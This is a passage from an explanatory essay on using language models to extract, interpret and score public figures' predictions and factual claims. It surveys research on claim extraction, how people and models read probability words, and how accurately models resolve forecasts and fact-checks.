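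All 15 of the model's predictions were on Arb's list, so it doesn't seem to have invented any. The four it missed were about falling fertility, policies to discourage births, a space station and a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects that the model excluded the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar predictions about space. If so, it may have read all 14 passages correctly but differed from Arb on which predictions to include and which to count separately.

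The agreement on scores is weaker evidence. Spicer adjusted the scoring prompt a few times to bring the results closer to Arb's, so the 7 out of 10 partly reflects that tuning.

The results also changed from run to run. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. o1 found from 12 to 17, and Spicer reported a single run that seemed representative. A writer's track record could therefore be almost three times as long in one GPT-4o run as in another.

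This was a small, early test on one article with fairly explicit predictions, and it used models from 2024 that much stronger ones have since replaced. Spicer's main doubt was whether the method would work on implicit predictions, which are common in conversation.

### Why splitting and merging change the score

Extraction determines how many claims go into a hit rate. Suppose a commentator has been right on 5 of 10 predictions and then predicts that a summit will produce deals on aircraft, soybeans and gas. Only the aircraft and soybean deals happen. If the software treats the remark as one prediction that requires all three deals, the record becomes 5 out of 11, or 45%. If it splits the remark into three predictions, the record becomes 7 out of 13, or 54%.

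Merging is harsher on remarks with more parts. If three unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all three is 51%. Splitting, by contrast, gives extra weight to people who describe one event in detail. One remedy is to give every remark the same total weight, however many claims it contains. In the summit example, the commentator would then get two thirds of a point for the remark and a score of 52%.

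*Podcast Predictions Retrospective* counts three predictions by the business professor Scott Galloway about Trump's trip to China, all marked correct, along with Keith's two reports about the same trip. These five are half of the site's ten correct predictions. Counting Galloway's forecast once and leaving out Keith's reports would reduce the overall hit rate from 67% to 55% (6 out of 11), with every other verdict unchanged.

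Claims have no obvious smallest unit. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, but someone could also extract "California exists". They ran four extraction methods on a set of chatbot answers and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims, depending on the method. Published counts for the same dataset can also differ. Chun and colleagues count 3,368 claims worth checking in the 8,192 sentences of MAD2, while *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026) reports 1,230 sentence-level candidates.

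### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson, who work at Microsoft Research, built a system called Claimify that can decline to extract a claim. It handles each sentence in three stages, looking at the surrounding text each time:

1. Selection: a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, and removes the parts that aren't.
2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning, and asks whether readers would agree on the right one given the context. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
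3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into separate claims and puts any information it has inferred from the context in square brackets.

For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or one field at each. If the surrounding text shows that one company makes solar panels and the other reduces farms' water use, Claimify can choose the second reading. If the text describes both only as environmental pioneers, Claimify drops the sentence. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model.

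A test compared Claimify with three other claim extraction methods on 396 answers written by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, compared with 89.1% to 99.2% for the other methods. Claimify agreed with human annotators on whether a sentence contained a factual claim 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the best of the other methods.

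A finer test divided sentences into individual pieces of information. A good extractor should keep "the American flag has 50 stars" and leave out the opinion that the flag is iconic. Claimify made the right choice for 87.9% of these pieces, compared with 76.9% for the next best method. Removing the disambiguation stage made its results on this test significantly worse, which suggests that looking for ambiguity helps even though Claimify drops few sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so it may have dropped some clear sentences and kept some ambiguous ones.

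Claimify would need changes before it could process podcasts. Chatbots write in complete sentences, while people interrupt each other and leave things unfinished, so Claimify could drop a much larger share of sentences. It looks for verifiable facts, and a prediction can't be verified when it is made. It may also accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no word in it is ambiguous, although a judge would need to know the period. The recording date would help, but it wouldn't show whether the speaker meant the past month or the past year.

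### Stock tips on YouTube

For *VideoConviction*, Galarnyk, Kejriwal and colleagues (2025) collected details of 29,200 videos from 22 YouTube channels that recommend American shares, filtered them by title and length, and chose 288 from across 2018 to 2024. Five experts spent 457 hours labelling these 43 hours of video. They marked where each recommendation started and ended, which stock it concerned, what the speaker advised doing with it, and how much conviction the speaker showed, on a scale from 1 to 3.

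Galarnyk and colleagues then asked language models to extract the same information from either the whole video or only the segment an expert had marked. The table gives the best F1 score of any model on each task, out of 100.

| Information to extract | Whole video | Marked segment |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 66 | 86 |
| Stock and advised action | 47 | 54 |
| Stock, action and conviction | 24 | 28 |

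The models were much better at identifying which stock a speaker was discussing than what the speaker recommended. They often misclassified general market commentary as advice to buy or sell. In a track record, this error would give people credit or blame for tips they never gave.

Cutting each video down to the right segment helped the models most with identifying the stock, because full videos also contain sponsors' messages and talk about other companies. These videos were at most 12 minutes long, and an episode of *All-In* is several times that length. A system for podcasts therefore has to search through more material to find the relevant segments, a task that experts did for the models here.

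Seeing the video also helped. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72 on naming the stock from a transcript of the marked segment and 86 when it also had the video, probably because on-screen charts showed the stock's symbol. Its score for getting both the stock and the action right rose from 45 to 54. With or without video, this combined score was about 63% of the score for the stock alone, so nearly all of the gain seems to have come from recognising more stocks rather than from understanding the advice better.

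The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The scores in the last row are also low because a model had to get all three items right, and conviction is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, adding conviction roughly halved the best scores, so the speaker's degree of certainty was the least reliable part of what these models extracted.

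## Scoring claims that are vague

Even a correctly extracted claim can be too vague to score. *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who predicts that Facebook "will likely remain the dominant social network for years to come." A judge would have to decide how probable "likely" is, what "dominant" means and how long "years to come" lasts. The article also offers a version that a judge could score, which gives a 95% probability that Facebook would have more than 2.5 billion monthly users one year later. But Facebook could reach that number and still lose its lead to a faster-growing rival, so a judge who used this version would be scoring a claim the analyst never made.

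### Five kinds of vagueness

Many predictions come without a probability. A commentator who says "the Republicans will hold the Senate" may be 60% or 95% sure. If the judge treats the remark as a forecast of 100% and the Republicans lose, the commentator gets the worst possible Brier score, 1.

Some speakers state probabilities in words instead of numbers. Stratfor, a private intelligence company, wrote in its forecast for 2006 that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of entering the country's Assembly of Experts. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that this could mean 20%, 50% or 80%. A judge therefore couldn't tell, even after the election, whether the forecast was good.

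A prediction with no deadline is almost impossible to refute. Someone who says Bitcoin will reach a million dollars can always say it will happen later.

When a forecast uses an undefined term, people are left arguing about what happened. Stratfor also predicted that the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme would probably end with Tehran "backing down". If the two sides reached a settlement, each could claim that the other had backed down. Forecasters have told Lehner and colleagues that they need such phrases because they convey meaning that a precise test might lose, in this case that Iran would accept less than it wanted.

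The last kind of vagueness is an unstated condition. An economist who said in January 2020 that unemployment would stay low that year was presumably assuming no pandemic. Every forecast rests on such assumptions, so a judge who excuses this economist needs a rule for which other surprises excuse a failed forecast.

A remark such as "A recession is likely soon" is vague in three ways. It gives no numerical probability, it sets no deadline, and economists define "recession" in more than one way.

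### What probability words mean to people

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he told a senior State Department official he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him what odds they had meant, and found that their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement none of them had noticed while working on the text together.

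Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each phrase a probability and a margin. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events whose odds they couldn't estimate. He also noticed that doubled hedges can mislead. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, multiplying them gives "we believe it likely" a probability of 56%, which almost no writer intends. Kent would count only the "likely", and software that analyzes podcasts needs a similar rule for "I think it'll probably happen".

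Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. Their view prevailed at first, but according to the CIA's review of *War and Chance*, standard lists of probability words became routine in American intelligence after 2007.

Official definitions have little effect on readers who don't have them in view. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. When people saw only the words, 59% of their best estimates fell inside the official range for the phrase, which for "likely" is 55% to 80%. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 82%. Putting the range in a table one click away raised the figure only to 64%, and fewer than half of the people given the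 link opened it.

In the same experiment, people took "likely" to mean 73% on average in these sentences and 75% without any context, so a judge might use about that number for an ordinary speaker. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points, so readings of 60% and 86% were both common. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.36 on the lower reading and 0.74 on the higher. "Unlikely" was less stable, averaging 29% in context and 22% without it, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. People who mostly predict that things won't happen will therefore get less reliable scores.

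Phrases built on "possible" are even worse. Mauboussin and Mauboussin asked 1,700 people about 23 expressions and found that most readings of "real possibility" lay between about 20% and 80%, the same spread Kent found for "serious possibility". Idioms add another problem, since native English speakers put a "slam dunk" at 93% on average, while other respondents put it at 81%.

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, spoke of a "distinct possibility" of an invasion. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey in which readings of that phrase ranged from 21% to 84%. Because the invasion happened, Sullivan's Brier score would be 0.62 if the phrase is read as 21% and 0.03 if it is read as 84%.

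People disagree about what probability phrases mean, even in large samples. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, and they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence officially defines as 40% to 50%. Kucharski also found, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, that people sometimes ranked two phrases one way and then gave them numbers that implied the opposite. More than half of the estimates were multiples of ten, so a judge who infers a probability of 73% is claiming more precision than most readers have.

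Several literature reviews have found that people differ in how they read a given word, but that each person reads it fairly consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that other studies dispute the consistency. If the reviews are right, a system should use the same group of readers for every speaker, so that a reader who always gives high numbers affects every speaker's record rather than only some.

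### How language models read the same words

A language model can read thousands of hedges for very little money, and on average it reads them much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. If the event doesn't happen, using the models' figure instead of people's worsens the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.26.

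The choice of model matters more than these averages suggest. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked what number the phrase meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. A publisher who saves money by using a small model to read hedges could get nearly meaningless numbers.

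Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its probabilities steadier, but it made different models disagree more. It also occasionally caused strange mistakes, as when one small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

A more serious problem for track records is that a model's own information about whether a claim is true affects its estimate of how confident the speaker was. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which models read sentences where a named person thinks something is "likely", "doubtful" or similar, and estimated how probable that person thought it was. When nobody could know the answer, as with a claim about how many pets someone's boss has, seven of the ten models matched the typical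 human reading better than individual people did. But when the statements were trivia that the models could identify as true or false, the six best models gave the same expressions probabilities that were on average 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger shift than people showed.

An automated judge usually scores a prediction after the event, when it may already have information about the outcome. If the same bias carries over from trivia to predictions, the judge will assign "likely" a higher probability when the event happened and a lower one when it didn't. Suppose a speaker means 70% by "likely" and is right 70% of the time, which gives an average Brier score of 0.21. If the judge assigns 73.5% to the successes and 66.5% to the failures, the score improves to 0.18, although the speaker's foresight is no better. The bias improves the scores of everyone who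 uses words, so people who give numbers look worse by comparison. A system can avoid it by recording the inferred probability when the prediction is made. For old predictions, it could use a model without web access whose training ended before the outcome.

### Dropping the claim

The simplest policy is to score only clear claims, which keeps the judge from inventing anything. Some remarks contain no forecast to score, such as when a guest calls something "possible" in Kent's sense, meaning that the odds are unknown. Extraction tools such as Claimify already skip sentences they can't interpret.

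Dropping vague claims can change who comes out ahead. Suppose two commentators each make 20 predictions. Anna is precise about ten subjects she knows well and gets eight right. On ten others she is vague, and a generous listener would say four of those came true. Ben is precise every time and gets 13 right. If the system counts all the predictions, Ben leads 65% to 60%. If it drops the vague ones, Anna leads 80% to 65%.

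Dropping vague claims can inflate a person's score even if they aren't vague on purpose. People speak more exactly about what they understand, so the dropped claims will tend to be their weakest. A publisher who drops vague claims should at least show how many were dropped. "80% of 10 scored predictions, with 10 too vague to score" is much more informative than "80%".

### Asking the speaker

Only the speaker knows what "likely" meant, so asking seems better than guessing. Mauboussin and Mauboussin describe a way to get a number from someone who doesn't think in percentages. The interviewer asks whether the person would rather bet on the predicted event or on drawing a green marble from a jar, for the same prize. If the person prefers the jar when 25 of its 100 marbles are green, they must think the event is less than 25% likely. The interviewer changes the mix until the person has no preference,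 and the share of green marbles is then the person's probability for the event.

Forecasters need to be asked what they meant by a vague phrase before the outcome is known. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as having meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, they had meant about 30%, and the general who wrote the report later explained that he had expected people to understand "not too good". That may well be true, but after the invasion failed, someone who had meant 60% would have had good reason to give the same explanation.

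Most public figures will also ignore the question, or answer it only for the predictions they feel sure about. If the system then drops the unanswered ones, it favours Anna over Ben again.

### Giving a range of scores

A judge who doesn't want to choose one reading of a vague claim can publish the best and worst scores consistent with its wording. If "likely" can mean anything from 60% to 86%, the Brier score ranges from 0.02 to 0.16 when the event happens and from 0.36 to 0.74 when it doesn't. This range accurately reflects the ambiguity of a single remark, but it makes comparing people difficult because the ranges of any two speakers who hedge a lot will probably overlap.

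The best possible average score comes from giving every hedge the meaning most favourable to the speaker, and the worst from giving every hedge the least favourable meaning, so collecting more predictions doesn't narrow the gap between them.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* proves that no single-number score can be strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability, so a forecaster may score just as well by reporting a different range from the one they believe.

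### Inferring probabilities from the text

Lehner and colleagues tested another approach, in which several people read a forecast and write down the probability it conveys. They applied it to 14 documents on international politics: nine forecasts by Stratfor, three by the defence publisher Jane's and two declassified American intelligence estimates. They extracted 237 unconditional forecasts, including very vague ones, keeping nearly the original wording and adding a time period where the text had none.

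Three experienced professionals read every document, and three more read the two intelligence estimates. They gave the probability that each forecast's text implied, regardless of their own views, and the researchers averaged their numbers. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, researched whether each event had happened, so the forecast's wording could not influence their decision.

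The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.70 between their numbers, although one reader averaged 71% and another 62%. Some forecasts were hard both to interpret and to check. One intelligence estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the chance of Turkey doing so at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two people checking the facts disagreed about whether it had. The researchers could assign an outcome to 187 of the 237 forecasts.

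| Inferred probability (to the nearest 10%) | Forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 24 | 25% |
| 40% to 60% | 43 | 40% |
| 70% to 80% | 63 | 73% |
| 90% to 100% | 57 | 81% |

Events that sounded more probable to the readers happened more often. Across the ten probability levels, the inferred probability differed from the actual frequency by an average of 11 points, compared with roughly 15 for the experts in Tetlock's studies, who gave their own numbers. The Brier score, calculated from the rounded probabilities, is about 0.20. Always answering 61%, the share of these events that happened, would have scored 0.24, so the documents contained some information.

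Lehner and colleagues trust the calibration results more than the error scores because the documents' authors chose what to write about, mostly difficult questions and events they thought would happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only forecasts near 75% will have a poor error score however well they understand the subject.

Hindsight might also have influenced the readers, who read 11 of the documents years after the events. For the other three, they gave their probabilities near the start of the forecast year. Calibration was almost the same for both groups of documents, with average gaps of 12 and 13 points. This is reassuring, but the two groups covered different events, so a small effect of hindsight could have gone unnoticed. Lehner and colleagues don't treat the result as general and recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

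*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) uses the same method to compare analysts' reports with crowd forecasts, and gives an argument for it. Stating forecasts as numbers doesn't come naturally to experts, so requiring it could put them at a disadvantage. A judge who infers probabilities from their reports can grade them on what they normally write.

However, the method measures how readers understood a forecast, which may differ from what the forecaster believed. If an analyst means 30% by "a fair chance", readers take it as 60%, and the event doesn't happen, the analyst's Brier score is 0.36 instead of 0.09. Scoring the readers' interpretation seems unfair to a private adviser, but it is easier to defend for a public figure, because listeners act on what they heard and a speaker who dislikes the inferred number can state a different one next time.

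### Averaging over plausible readings

Inferring a probability works for words like "likely" but not for a missing deadline or an undefined term. Forethought's proposal to average over the plausible readings also covers those, but it includes no method for weighting them.

A judge scoring the claim "A recession is likely soon" might interpret "likely" as 70% and "soon" as within 12, 18 or 24 months, giving those three readings weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a recession begins in the fifteenth month, the 12-month reading is false and the other two, with a total weight of 0.5, are true.

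The averaged Brier score is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. A judge who picked a single reading would have given the speaker either 0.49 for a failed forecast or 0.09 for a successful one. Averaging keeps the score from depending entirely on one arguable choice.

When a prediction is true on some readings and false on others, the judge has to average the scores for each reading, not the outcomes. If the judge instead calls a 70% prediction "half true" and scores it against an outcome of 0.5, the penalty is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. That is lower than the 0.09 the speaker would get if the prediction were true on every reading.

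Even the correct calculation changes what the score rewards. If the readings that turned out true have a total weight of *w* and the speaker states a probability of *p*, the averaged score is (*p* − *w*)² + *w*(1 − *w*). The best probability to state is therefore *w*, which depends partly on how the judge divides up the word "soon". When *w* is 0.5, even a speaker who foresaw the exact month of the recession would do best by saying "50%" and could score no better than 0.25.

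The weights are the judge's own opinion, and the score depends heavily on them. A weight of 0.8 on the 12-month reading would have given a score of 0.41, and a weight of 0.2 would have given 0.17. A judge can consult surveys of what people understand by probability words such as "likely", but those surveys don't cover "soon", so a judge who wants evidence about that word would have to ask a sample of listeners.

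Averaging can also favour the vague speaker over a precise one, because it penalises the vague speaker less when the event comes late. Someone who said "70% within 12 months" would score 0.49 for the same recession, compared with 0.29 for the person who said "soon". If the recession had come in the eighth month, both would have scored 0.09.

Readings that a judge chooses after the outcome are the least trustworthy. A judge who dislikes the speaker might decide, once the recession has come, that "soon" could also have meant six months. Giving that reading a weight of 0.25 and reducing the other weights in proportion raises the score from 0.29 to 0.34. A sympathetic judge could instead add a three-year reading and lower the score to 0.24. Neither judge has to be dishonest, because knowing when the recession came makes some readings seem more natural. The judge can prevent this by publishing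 the readings and their weights when the claim enters the database, before anyone knows the outcome.

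## Deciding whether a claim came true

Once a judge has settled what a claim means, someone still has to find out whether it was true. This is easy for well-documented events such as a cut in interest rates. But many claims on podcasts can't be checked against an official record, and a language model that judges thousands of them will get some wrong.

### What the judge does

To decide whether a claim came true, a language model usually writes a test for the claim, searches the web for evidence, decides which sources to trust, and gives a verdict with links to the evidence. If the evidence can't settle the claim, the model should abstain.

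Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that a battery factory in Michigan would break ground in July 2026. The test for this prediction should name the site and state whether clearing the land counts. A search in August might find a company press release announcing that work has begun, a local reporter's account of a visit to the site, and a 2025 article that mentions the July date. The reporter's account is the best evidence, because the company wants to appear on schedule and the 2025 article only describes a plan. A judge that finds only the 2025 article has no grounds to score the prediction as right or wrong.

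In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate judge that they built at FutureSearch to resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. Three agents (language models that run their own web searches) research each question separately. All three use Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but one has different instructions. When they disagree, as they did on 131 questions, a fourth agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gives its own answer as a tiebreaker.

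Abstaining was the weakest step. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions. Bosse and colleagues found that these agents tend to accept the snippets in Google's search results without checking whether the question's rules allow that source. An expert who reviewed 100 of the questions by hand thought three should be annulled, and the full system had identified one of them.

### Factual claims and promises

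A judge can check a factual claim without waiting for events, but often has to do arithmetic. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In August 2023 President Biden said that American inflation was close to 3%, the lowest among leading economies. Two years later President Trump said that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate that "we can find anywhere in the world". The American records behind these remarks are about ten spreadsheets of consumer prices and a police file of individual crimes. Both remarks also make comparisons with places abroad, which American records can't settle.

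Theologitis and colleagues generated 53,368 claims about databases that hold 4.6 million records on average. No model can read that much text at once, so it has to write a program to do the calculation. Each model had to decide whether the data supported a claim, contradicted it or couldn't settle it. More than half of the 30 models scored below 55%, and models of all kinds had trouble recognising claims that the data couldn't settle. The open models in this test were fairly small, so the best current systems should do better. However, a judge that reads only news articles would be checking what journalists wrote about the numbers.

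Promises are different again, because people keep them in stages and sometimes go back on them. In *PLEDGETRACKER*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) worked with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, on software that produces a dated list of events related to a promise and leaves the verdict to a person. The software searches for the promise, uses a language model to generate more specific questions, and searches again with those. GPT-4o then extracts events from the articles, converts phrases such as "two days ago" into dates, and removes events that only give background. This filtering matters because Full Fact's staff had found only 27% of 1,559 candidate events useful.

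Between June and September 2025, two Full Fact fact-checkers, who also co-authored the paper, used PledgeTracker to follow 68 promises from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto. They judged 76% of the events it kept to be useful. It kept 55% of the useful events it found, but it probably reported a smaller share of all relevant events because it may not have found them all.

An ordinary chatbot, GPT-4o with web search, did far worse in a smaller comparison. Only one of the 61 links it returned was from the week the fact-checkers had asked about. A system that ignores dates can count a government's promise as kept because of something that happened before the election.

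Staff at the charity Full Fact review everything before publication. JournalismAI's *Full Fact* reports that the charity and its partners at Cambridge raised their model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, which the charity still considers too low for unsupervised use. At one stage the software treated a county council's hiring of 17 teachers as progress on a national promise about education.

### How far professional fact-checkers agree

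Even professional fact-checkers often rate the same claim differently. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had rated only one statement in ten. Their agreement on those statements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, according to an abstract of an earlier version quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Checking how fact-checkers check?*, 2017). Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two outlets mostly agreed about outright truths and falsehoods, and differed more over statements in between.

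Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a more encouraging conclusion from a larger sample. They used software to find 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and 2022. The ratings were identical for 70% of them. They read the other 228 pairs and found only one real contradiction. The two organisations used different scales in 98 cases, emphasised different things in 59, and checked slightly different claims in 57. For instance, Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because members' office budgets had gone up.

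Fact-checkers therefore seem to disagree about labels much more than about facts. This is less reassuring for people who read scores than for people who read the articles, because scores are calculated from the labels. A publisher can avoid some of this disagreement by using one scale and one wording of each claim for everyone. The pay rise would still be hard to judge, because someone has to decide how much credit to give a false claim with something true behind it.

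### Two records that software graded

David Schnurr (schnerd, 2025) built the website that grades predictions made on *All-In*. After his software extracts and validates the predictions, a language model with web search labels each one "right", "wrong", "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, or "inconclusive" if it is too early to know.

Most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip. David Friedberg had the best record overall and Palihapitiya the worst. Jason Calacanis improved from 40% in 2020 to 68% in 2025, but this may have little to do with foresight. Any 2025 prediction scored that same year must have been about the near future, while the 2020 predictions had five years to be proved wrong.

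Schnurr checked for bias by having both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 grade the predictions. The models agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts, and where they differed, Grok was more likely to choose "wrong". Both marked the same number of political predictions right, though not necessarily the same ones. If every prediction has one correct verdict, one model must be wrong in each of the 11% of cases where they differ, so at least one of them has an error rate of 5.5% or more. The comparison sets no upper limit on either model's error rate, because both could be wrong about the same predictions.

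*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), by Dave Goldblatt, covers a single writer in much more depth. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of today's AI, had published 474 posts on Substack since May 2022. Goldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 claims from them and score each against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that the models could check, and did best on specific technical faults. The models rated 57% of his 120 claims about AI models inventing facts as supported, and 41% of his 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI as contradicted.

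Goldblatt ran two processes. In one, Claude judged the claims and stored its verdicts without sources or reasoning. In the other, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation. No human verified the verdicts. In a discussion on frontpage, a reader asked why the dataset marked as "supported" a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt conceded that the dataset contains no evidence for this verdict ("Right now it's just 'Claude said so'") but said that evidence exists, including investigations by the American road safety regulator.

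Goldblatt also conceded the deeper problem of using a language model to score claims about language models. If Marcus is right that these systems are unreliable, their verdicts on his claims are unreliable too. Using AI companies' documentation doesn't solve this, because the companies have little reason to document their own failures. Marcus does not appear to have published a response.

Goldblatt defended the dataset by arguing that the two processes agree on the clearest groups of claims, and that the overall pattern is informative even if a reader can dispute any single verdict. This would be true if the errors were random, since random errors partly cancel out over 120 claims. But if a model consistently scores one sort of claim too leniently, those errors won't cancel out. Another reader on frontpage pointed out that some "supported" claims were banal, such as one that a cat holding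 a remote control shouldn't have a human hand.

### How accurate the models are

Prediction markets provide some of the best measurements, because every question has an official answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, was right on 89.3% of questions from Polymarket, a large exchange for bets on events. People's proposed answers were right 98.2% of the time. In one study the survey cites, 99.7% of the answers on sports were correct.

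Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models 1,189 questions from Kalshi. For each question, all three models received the same search results, up to ten in total. Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 59%. The best method, a vote weighted by each model's confidence, scored 83%. Results varied widely by subject.

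| Subject | Questions | Combined answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 269 | 93% |
| Elections | 80 | 91% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 88% |
| Politics | 311 | 79% |
| Economics | 21 | 67% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66% |
| Companies | 50 | 58% |

Investors on a podcast mostly talk about companies, the economy and politics, so an average over all subjects flatters a judge of their predictions.

The FutureSearch system did much better. An expert checked 100 of its answers and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. From these four errors, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. The system's agents used stronger models than Kota's and could keep searching until they found something. Their questions were also easier, because the software had written 14,073 and kept only 1,499 after discarding those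 that looked ambiguous or hard for an agent to resolve. Claims taken from a conversation haven't been filtered this way, so 5% is probably close to the best error rate that a publisher could hope for with those models.

The largest test on factual claims by politicians is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025). They asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Models working from memory had macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings) of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Reasoning at length raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very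 little.

When DeVerna and colleagues gave models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. They conclude that models reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because a summary of PolitiFact's article about a claim comes close to containing the rating. It does show that a model can find and apply a verdict a professional has already reached. That is useful for scoring politicians who repeat themselves, but nobody has checked most of what a podcast guest says.

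The low scores also exaggerate how bad the models were, because a model gets no credit for answering "Mostly False" when PolitiFact chose "False". Snopes would also be marked wrong fairly often under that rule.

### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

Schnurr and Goldblatt both used a second model to check the first. This check is more useful when the two models make different mistakes.

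*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) measures how often leading models disagree. Its publisher, Lenz, sells fact-checking and so benefits if people distrust a single chatbot's answer. Lenz took 997 recent claims submitted by its users and asked five models with web search to rate each one on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". All five gave the same rating to 37% of the claims. On 23%, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, and on 34 claims one model answered "True" and another "False". The claims had no reference answers, so the study can't show which model was right. Lenz also gave the models no way to abstain, so they had to rate claims that a careful judge might have declined to rate.

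Much of the disagreement was about degree. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 60% of the claims "True", while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research rated only 32% "True". If "Mostly True" is included, the figures are 67% and 60%, and all five models fall between 60% and 73%. The models were also unanimous far more often when the majority answer was "True" than when it was "Mostly True", much as Lim found with human fact-checkers. But a 13-point gap between judges can still reverse the order of two commentators, so a ranking needs the same judge for every commentator, just as it needs the same readers to interpret vague words.

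Models can differ in how much partial credit they give, even when their accounts of the facts agree. For *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Dan Taylor-Watt (2025) had three chatbots score the same predictions out of ten. One prediction was that OpenAI would rename ChatGPT "Chat", which didn't happen. ChatGPT and Claude gave it 0. Gemini mentioned a visual redesign and OpenAI's reported purchase of the address chat.com, and gave it 2.

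Mistakes are harder to detect when the models agree, and Kota found many shared mistakes. If three models are each right 82% of the time and err independently, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. All three models were given the same search results, so one misleading article could cause them all to err. They may also have been trained on much of the same text.

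After the models read one another's reasoning, the accuracy of their vote fell to 76%, because they often changed correct answers in response to confidently worded but mistaken arguments.

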